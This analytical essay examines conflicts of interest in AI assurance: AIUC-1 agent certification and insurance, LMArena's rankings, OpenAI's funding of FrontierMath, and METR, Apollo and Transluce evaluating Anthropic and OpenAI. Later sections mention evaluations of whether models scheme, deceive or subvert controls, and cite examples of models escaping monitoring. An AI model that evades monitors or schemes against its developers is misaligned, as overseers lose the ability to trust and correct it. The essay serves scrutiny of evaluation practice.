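The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and sells both certification against it and insurance for the agents. It has built its business on the idea that an insurer ought to judge agents carefully, because it can lose far more than a testing fee when they fail.

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. Its first investors were led by Nat Friedman, the former GitHub chief, and included Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). Mann therefore has a stake in both a model developer and a company that certifies products built on such models. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

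### One company, most of the jobs

AIUC drafts and revises AIUC-1 itself, with a lot of outside advice. Cofounder Rune Kvist says AIUC met more than 500 people at companies that use AI agents (*Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in AIUC). The accounting firm Sensiba says the consortium that backs the standard includes more than 250 security executives. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents.

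Some of the advisers are also customers. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, contributed technical advice and was the first company to earn the certificate. Companies that build agents know which safeguards work, but they also benefit if the standard asks for what they already do. The banks and other buyers in the consortium have the opposite interest, which helps offset this, but AIUC makes the final decisions. Kvist says AIUC had to make "judgment calls" about harms to society because individual buyers don't worry much about them. One example is whether to check if a product could help someone launch a large cyberattack.

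AIUC also approves the auditors. It approved Schellman first, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full approval on November 4, 2026. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI auditing clients' operational controls under the scheme. AIUC calls its approval accreditation, but it also tests and certifies, which an accreditation body in the ISO sense may not do. Schellman is accredited by ANAB, but it describes that accreditation as covering ISO/IEC 42001, a standard whose publisher does not certify.

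Auditors collect evidence and write the report. Sensiba says they must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, agrees with Zeltser, but Mindgard, which sells testing software, says the auditor is responsible for performing the tests. The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass new tests each quarter. AIUC hasn't published what happens to a client that fails a quarterly test.

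The client has some control over the result too, because it chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser, a security executive, also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A company could get a valid certificate for a customer service agent that only looks up orders, then sell a version that also issues refunds, a function the certificate wouldn't cover.

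Kvist says that much of the standard requires disclosure and leaves buyers to decide what is safe enough, since a hospital and a shop will tolerate different risks. That limits the damage a lenient standard can do, but only if buyers read the report instead of just checking for the certificate.

### Repairing the agent before grading it

Before it signs a contract, AIUC compares the client's safeguards with the standard and estimates how much work the client has to do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff then help the client fix the gaps, including with policy updates and "technical implementation", before AIUC runs the tests. Rajiv Dattani, a cofounder of AIUC, says that one customer with two or three employees needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place.

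ISO/IEC 17065 bars product certifiers from helping clients fix the products they certify. AIUC's help is useful to a tiny company that may have no one else to ask, and it may well make the company's product safer. But AIUC would find it awkward to fail an agent that its own staff had just repaired.

As evidence that the process works, Kvist says that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of tests, and that repairs often cut that rate by 90%, to about 2.5%. The improvement is probably real for the attacks tested, but it is weaker evidence of protection against new ones. The interviewer raised the study *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers who could adapt to a defense eventually got past every defense they faced. Kvist replied that there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, and that AIUC adds new research and incidents to its tests each quarter.

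A 2.5% failure rate can also matter a great deal. If 1,000 people try attacks of that kind on a bank's agent, about 25 will succeed. That is more acceptable if the agent only answers questions about opening hours than if it can move customers' savings.

### What AIUC earns

Developers pay AIUC for certification every year. AIUC publishes no price list, but Kvist called the interviewer's suggested range of five to six figures broadly correct. Larger products cost more to certify because there are more ways to attack them. AIUC has also experimented with certifying an agent separately for one customer, such as a bank that wants tests on its own policies and data. Developers will pay for this because it can win them a contract.

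Insurance is AIUC's second source of income. AIUC designs the policies and assesses the risk, and an established insurer, called the carrier, pays the claims. Dattani explained that AIUC would act as a managing general agent, a firm that prices and sells policies on a carrier's behalf, and that its pay would depend on the carrier's profit from them. Large losses would leave AIUC with much less or nothing. Mindgard names Beazley as one carrier. Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable, whose software writes code, became the first coding agent platform with the certificate in August 2026.

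AIUC said at its launch that its policies covered up to $50 million in losses. That is a lot for a start-up selling a chatbot, but it would cover only a quarter of the $200 million in damage that a $20 coding agent can cause, according to a claim Neely repeats.

### Does an insurer want accurate tests?

The founders argue that insurance stops AIUC from lowering its standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave good ratings to bad bonds while the bonds' issuers paid them. When the founders were asked about this, Kvist replied that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC would lose money if agents it approved caused losses. AIUC would also lose business by being too strict, like the fire insurers who founded UL, which Kvist cites as a successful example.

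The argument is good for an insurer that pays claims but weaker for AIUC, which earns a commission. Suppose a developer pays $100,000 a year for its certificate, and AIUC's share of the profit on all its policies is $2 million a year. The developer's agent is unsafe, with a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million claim that would wipe out that share. Certifying the agent brings AIUC $100,000 a year and costs it an expected $40,000, while the carrier's expected loss is $1 million. So the carrier has a strong reason to want an accurate test, but AIUC, which runs the test, would gain an expected $60,000 a year by passing the agent.

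Kvist's answer is that carriers would refuse to work with AIUC after large losses, and it would go out of business. If its owners stood to lose a company worth $100 million, the same 2% chance would cost them $2 million on average, far more than the fee. Most of the pressure on AIUC therefore comes from the fear of losing its carriers, which works only if the carriers can tell bad testing from bad luck.

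They may not be able to for some time. The unsafe agent in the example has a 94% chance of going three years without a claim. Meanwhile, AIUC's investors would see certificates sold and premiums coming in. Kvist predicted that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). A start-up competing for a market of that size has a reason to sign up customers quickly and worry about rare losses later.

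Growth also makes bad testing easier to detect if failures are independent. With 100 such agents, the chance of at least one claim in a year is 87%, so the carriers would soon notice. But many agents run on the same few models, so a new way of getting past one model's safeguards could work on dozens of certified agents in the same week, after years without a failure. A hundred policies of $50 million each add up to $5 billion. A carrier would probably cap its total exposure well below that, and it would have no financial reason to care about losses above the cap.

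The limit on a single policy has a similar effect. With a $50 million limit, the carrier pays the same for a $60 million loss as for a $600 million one. It benefits from making failures less likely but gains nothing by making the largest ones smaller. Kvist points to American nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and the government covers losses above a cap, which he puts at $15 billion. He argues that the insurers still inspect plants and enforce good practice. That may be true, but someone other than the insurer then has to take responsibility for the worst cases.

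Insurers also respond only to losses that someone can claim for. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the passenger can demand the refund, but a job applicant may never learn that a biased AI agent ranked her too low.

The carriers depend heavily on AIUC's judgment, too. They have almost no data on past AI losses, so AIUC plans to give them its test results, which they can use to estimate how often an agent will fail and what each failure will cost. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, the certificate and the premium will both be wrong, and the carrier won't find out until it has to pay. It could protect itself by hiring another evaluator to repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests, as the engineering colleges did for pollution audits in Gujarat. The carrier has the most to lose and could refuse to insure agents whose developers wouldn't cooperate.

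Finally, a developer can have the certificate without the insurance. Stan says certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, but Mindgard says the policy is a separate product that a company may buy after it is certified. Dattani thinks nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that some low-risk products don't need insurance. If nobody insures an agent, AIUC collects the fee without the risk of a claim. A buyer persuaded by the insurance argument should therefore ask whether the agent has a policy, how large it is and what it excludes.

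Insurance would be a stronger incentive if the assessor's own capital were at risk. AI Frontiers published a proposal to make liability insurance mandatory for AI developers, so that insurers would judge the risk with their own money at stake. Harbor, a rival start-up, says it will do something similar voluntarily. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). But it has raised only $10 million, so it would need a larger insurer's help to pay a $50 million claim.

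The argument works best for small, frequent, visible failures, such as wrong refunds or brief leaks of customer data. Insurers would learn from these quickly. Kvist wants to start with them and move on to larger risks as insurers gain confidence. For rare disasters, the buyer needs some other reason to trust the tests.

No one has shown that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. In Zeltser's summary, the security researcher Zack Korman objects to the structure, arguing that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could make it easier to check whether it passes agents it should fail by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how many agents fail a quarterly test and what happens to those that fail.

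### The accountants' version

AIUC-1 gained a much better-known partner in October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA members already write SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines whether a service company has suitable controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for these reports. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the new offering as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. According to Desai, the offering includes quarterly retesting of the agent.

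A SOC 2 examination might establish that only authorized employees can open a customer database, but it wouldn't normally test whether a stranger can persuade the company's agent to reveal another customer's address. AIUC's tests are designed to check this. Quarterly retests also help with a product that changes often, although an update released the day after a test could be in use for nearly three months before the next one.

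Attaching AIUC-1 to a SOC 2 report puts part of the work under rules that AIUC doesn't control. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports need a state license, and their firms undergo peer review. But this oversight covers the accountants' examination, and the offering doesn't by itself change who writes AIUC-1 or runs its tests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call the offering the first "comprehensive, independent review" of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Independent" describes the accountant better than AIUC, which may have helped repair the agent and may also be selling insurance to the agent's developer.

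SOC 2 clients choose their auditors, and Zeltser says that firms promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The accountants' institute also gains from the partnership, because its members get a new service to sell. Desai calls the offering a promising step, but her firm, Schellman, audits against AIUC-1.

### URAC and health AI

URAC has accredited American health care organizations for 35 years. Like AIUC, it writes requirements for AI and sells reviews against them, but it does not provide insurance. Its requirements cover the development and use of health AI. URAC calls these reviews accreditation, but in ISO's terms they are closer to certification because URAC is judging organizations that make or use AI.

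URAC opened its health AI accreditation program in September 2025, after drafting it with help from an advisory committee of health insurers, medical providers, pharmacies, technology companies and lawyers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, developers applying for accreditation explain how they govern their training data, test a product before release and deal with a model whose accuracy declines over time. Hospitals explain how they train staff, monitor the AI and check that it suits their own patients.

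URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, says URAC looks at "the quality of the program", not the code. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, URAC could therefore approve a hospital's procedures without finding out how many tumors the hospital's X-ray system misses.

To keep its decisions fair, URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board reviews the application. "Nobody can buy our accreditation," Griffin says. Anonymous review should stop the board from favoring a famous hospital, although with so few applicants at the start, a board member might recognize a large academic hospital from its description. Anonymity also doesn't reduce URAC's interest in attracting applicants, and the number who apply depends partly on how demanding the requirements are.

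By the end of 2025, about ten organizations had signed contracts and more than 20 states had asked URAC about the program, according to Fierce Healthcare. Some of the states were considering laws to promote accreditation. Griffin says few organizations will seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators won't require it until many organizations have it. If a state did require it, organizations there couldn't go without it, so URAC would be under less pressure to be lenient. But unless the state also accepted other accreditors, URAC would have less reason to keep its prices down.

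The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month but sells no assessments. Companies declare their own compliance, and the association offers no badge. It has no assessment revenue to protect, and it once tightened a standard for step counters on wearable devices after the industry complained that the original was too easy. But nobody checks the companies' declarations, and the association doesn't know how widely they use its standard. URAC's review involves a conflict of interest, but it is probably still worth having for patients, since no one has shown that the fees have made URAC lenient.

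### LMArena: ranking the customers

A benchmark can have the same conflict as a written standard. LMArena runs a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. LMArena turns the votes into scores. If model A scores d points more than model B, A should win about this share of their contests, leaving ties aside:

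1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 16 points only about 52%.

The ranking began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its organizers formed a company in 2025. The company raised $100 million that May and began selling evaluations in September, with model developers among its intended customers. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, reported sales at an annual rate of about $30 million, and shortened its name to Arena. It now sells services to companies whose products it ranks, and a high rank brings those companies very valuable publicity.

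The best evidence of bias in the ranking predates those sales. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million contests among 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they also had an interest in the result.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that LMArena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena also showed some companies' models to visitors far more often than others'. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all LMArena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models that do well with LMArena's visitors.

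To measure the advantage, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of LMArena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of its contests on a related automated test, while the version whose training mix was 70% LMArena data won 49.9%. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received scores 17 points apart. A developer could therefore gain points by picking the higher-scoring copy, without improving the model.

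Luck alone can add a fair amount to a developer's best score when it tries many versions. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 8 points, the best score would be about 16 points too high on average. In the researchers' simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but those versions also differed in quality.

LMArena disputed much of the study. It said its policy on testing before release was public, that any developer could submit models, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It objected that the 112% gain came from an automated test in which an AI model judges the answers, not from votes on its site. It also argued that the simulation confused choosing a better model with inflating a score. Visitors keep voting after a release, so a score that was too high by luck should fall.

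LMArena is right that the effect of luck disappears, as long as new votes come to outweigh the old ones, but real differences between versions remain. A developer that tries 27 versions can find the one whose style visitors like most, and that version will keep its high score even if it is no better at other tasks. For example, in April 2025 Meta advertised second place for an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and was not the version it released. The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. LMArena said that Meta hadn't followed LMArena's policy as intended. It also published the contests for people to examine and changed its rules.

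The study therefore showed that LMArena treated developers unequally and that developers could gain from this, but the size of the effect on the ranking is still disputed. It didn't show that anyone paid for a better rank. LMArena wasn't yet selling evaluations when the researchers collected their data, and it may have shown visitors the leading companies' models more often because people wanted to try them. LMArena's sales now give it a financial reason to keep those companies happy, so repeating the study on data from 2026 would provide much better evidence about the effect of payment.

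### FrontierMath: a benchmark that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch didn't mention at first that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

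The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025. Some mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI was the sponsor. Epoch admitted it should have been more open and explained that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. It also disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Epoch said it would withhold about 50 solutions from OpenAI to check whether the company's models did better on problems whose solutions it had.

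In April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch ran its own test and the model scored about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's 25% doesn't show cheating, since it could have other causes. OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or better tools, the two sets of problems weren't the same, and the released o3 differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December.

A later comparison used a harder group of problems that Epoch had added, again with OpenAI's funding. Epoch gave OpenAI the solutions to 28 problems and held back those to 20. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If the model had been trained on the solutions, it would have done better on the 28. The comparison covers few problems and only one model, but unlike a promise not to train on the problems, it is direct evidence of whether having the solutions helped.

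Epoch was wrong to keep the sponsor's name from contributors and readers, whether or not the funding affected any score. Readers who saw the 25% result in December couldn't allow for a conflict they didn't know about. The problems Epoch held back at least gave it a way to look for an effect afterward. AIUC could do the same with its certificates by keeping some attacks secret while it helps a client with repairs. It could then publish how often the finished agent fails against those attacks and against the ones its developer had already seen.

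## Frontier AI evaluators that write their own rules

Epoch tested OpenAI's models on a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is probably the best-known outside evaluator of the most capable ("frontier") models. It avoids Epoch's conflict by taking no money from AI companies. But it helped write a standard for evaluations like its own, and it can't do most of its work unless developers give it access.

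### What the evaluators live on

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can pay its staff without fees from developers.

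Donors can also bias an evaluator, because people who fund an organization that looks for catastrophic risks may expect it to find some. METR's recent record gives this worry little support, since in autumn 2026 it twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low.

METR does accept access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's work. The access matters more, because as an ordinary customer METR could test a closed model but wouldn't see its raw reasoning or how the company uses it internally. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a page on METR's site, lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

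METR has also advised the companies it assesses. It prototyped the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many developers adopted policies based on it. METR (2025) says it has continued to help companies develop those policies. It now reviews how Anthropic judges itself against such thresholds. International rules would restrict a certifier that advised the companies it assessed. METR isn't a certifier and doesn't sell the advice, but it would still find it awkward to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

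Other evaluators have different interests. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for reading their transcripts. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models scheme against their developers, and it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If AI developers buy Watcher, Apollo will be evaluating its own customers. Goodfire sells a platform for analyzing what happens inside a model. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company that installs AI systems for its clients.

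### AEF-1 and the developers' guidance

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, produced AEF-1 with contributions from METR staff. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Its independence rules require evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer. Evaluators can cite the standard in negotiations, so that a developer that refuses reasonable access is rejecting a published norm rather than one evaluator's request.

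For example, Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. A reader should be able to learn who covered the costs, what Transluce asked to see and what OpenAI refused. But Transluce will write that account itself, and its announcement names nobody who will check it. OpenAI could object to a false statement about access, but it would have no reason to object if Transluce overstated its own independence. In ISO's terms, this is a first-party declaration by the evaluator, which is weaker than accreditation because no outsider asks to see the contract.

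The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies being assessed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its guidance on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes practices among those companies and gives three reasons to bring in an outsider: to confirm a developer's result, to make it more robust by using independent methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. The outsider can help when the developer measures what a model can do or when it checks whether the safeguards work.

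Suppose a developer concludes that its model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus. It could ask a biosecurity group to check that conclusion by rerunning the developer's tests or designing new ones. Under the guidance it could also do neither, because the forum recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate" and lets its members decide when that is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without settling what that means.

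Evaluators and developers have both written rules that suit them. Evaluators gain from a standard that entitles them to more access, and they are unlikely to set a test of independence that they would fail. Developers gain from guidance that lets them choose what is assessed, when and by whom. The developers' conflict of interest is more serious because they are deciding how closely others may examine them, and the public is harmed if they decide badly. If evaluators ask for too much access, the likely result is wasted time and some added risk of a leak.

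In 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The security risk is therefore real, and the developers' advice on it deserves attention, but AEF-1 is the better guide to how much access an evaluator needs. Neither developers nor evaluators are well placed to decide whether an evaluator is independent enough. The governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have less commercial stake, but their July 2026 guidance covers how to run automated tests well, not how to judge an evaluator's independence.

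### Four levels of assurance

A report labeled an "independent evaluation" might be based on a week of testing the public product or on months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper quoted earlier, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks, including those from models it uses only internally. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes even less for granted, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that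 the company was deceiving it about anything important. The paper describes neither level as feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.

For example, a developer might claim that a filter blocks requests for help with weapons. An auditor at the lowest level could attack the filter on a copy the developer supplied. With more access, the auditor could read the internal test records and question the engineers who built the filter. To reach the top level, it would also have to confirm that the developer wasn't running an unfiltered version somewhere else. TÜV Rheinland never had that kind of assurance about PIP, which hid its industrial silicone before each visit.

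The paper warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A single audit, however long, wouldn't track those changes. The paper recommends periodic deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A finding would expire when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true.

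The paper is itself an example of evaluators helping to write the rules. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes as an institute founded to set standards for audits. Brundage has written that AVERI isn't trying to be the auditor, but several of his coauthors work for organizations that assess frontier models (METR, Apollo and Transluce) or sell certification (AIUC and UL Solutions). According to the paper, its authors don't all endorse every claim and don't speak for their employers.

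Some of the recommendations would benefit these organizations. Governments would require audits when they buy AI, which would create customers, and the "AI evaluation ecosystem" would set up its own accreditation program, which could let established evaluators decide who may compete with them. Other recommendations would constrain them, including the conflict-of-interest rules described earlier and a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. Evaluators who wanted only to protect their business would have left that body out. But if legislators adopt the accreditation program and postpone the oversight body, they will enact the half of the plan that better serves the evaluators.

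### METR inside Anthropic

The paper's account of current practice was soon out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company had also signed a White House accord in which it pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

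Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

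Anthropic argues that evaluators should see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors. It sensibly requires evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic decides who meets that requirement.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. The assessment took only about 27 weeks of one person's work, but the interviews and internal records put it closer to AAL-2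 than to AAL-1.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on September 12 with a similar one. The program OpenAI later announced was narrower than his pledge. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each assessor has an agreed subject and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for it. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than the promise.

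| Arrangement | Subject and size | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of models and safety practices; six staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice; six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
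| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Independent, subject to redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks; six weeks | Editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
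| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR takes no compensation for risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides equipment and desks. Apollo's disclosure terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't cover payment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire refused. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make its models safer, but a company that OpenAI might buy isn't an obvious choice to tell the public how safe those models are.

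Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI keeps a lot of control even though it pays no fee. OpenAI must approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning, many old transcripts and some of the documents in which the company argues that its models are safe. If Transluce asks for more, OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can tell readers what it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed and how this affected its conclusions.

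The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide a serious problem from the public. Suppose the internal model often deceives people and the released ones hardly ever do. Transluce's public report would describe the released models accurately, but readers would not know that the company's staff were using a worse one. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete report and can act on the finding, but it can't create the public pressure that publication would.

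Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo will need either OpenAI's confirmation or logs that show it. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also makes an employee's warning hardest to publish when the company has kept no record. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

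Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models would act against users. An inconclusive report could still be useful if it explains exactly which questions OpenAI's limits left open. If Apollo had no right to explain this, readers might take "we found no evidence of subversion" as good news.

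### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available record of how an evaluator behaves once a developer has given it access. In a review published in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research (METR, 2026).

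*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) examined the company's next report, in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers, all from METR, saw the internal version of the report but nothing else. They had agreed to the job before the October announcement, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

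Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for the low risk matters to anyone relying on the result, because models are becoming more capable and a reassurance based on their limits won't last.

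The internal version also contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an example of how a model escapes notice could help someone else do the same. But a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake. Because METR disclosed its view, readers now know to trust the monitoring less, but not how much less.

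The private version also differed from the public one on the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up research a lot, but by less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

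In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where the redactions did more damage. Anthropic had a broad right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's team had started work in August, so these terms may not be the ones announced in October.

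METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports the public part of the evidence. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. An outside statistician could examine the public evidence, but would have to rely on METR's account of how the redacted evidence affected the final judgment.

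METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This makes the report much more honest than one with silent omissions, but readers still can't repeat the analysis without the missing evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers private because other accountants know roughly what the auditor did with them. If AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, other researchers need to see the evidence, not just the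 conclusions, to check whether the methods work and to write a good standard.

### Access that the developer can end

SE Gyges thinks the Anthropic arrangement can't work because METR has too few people, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside.

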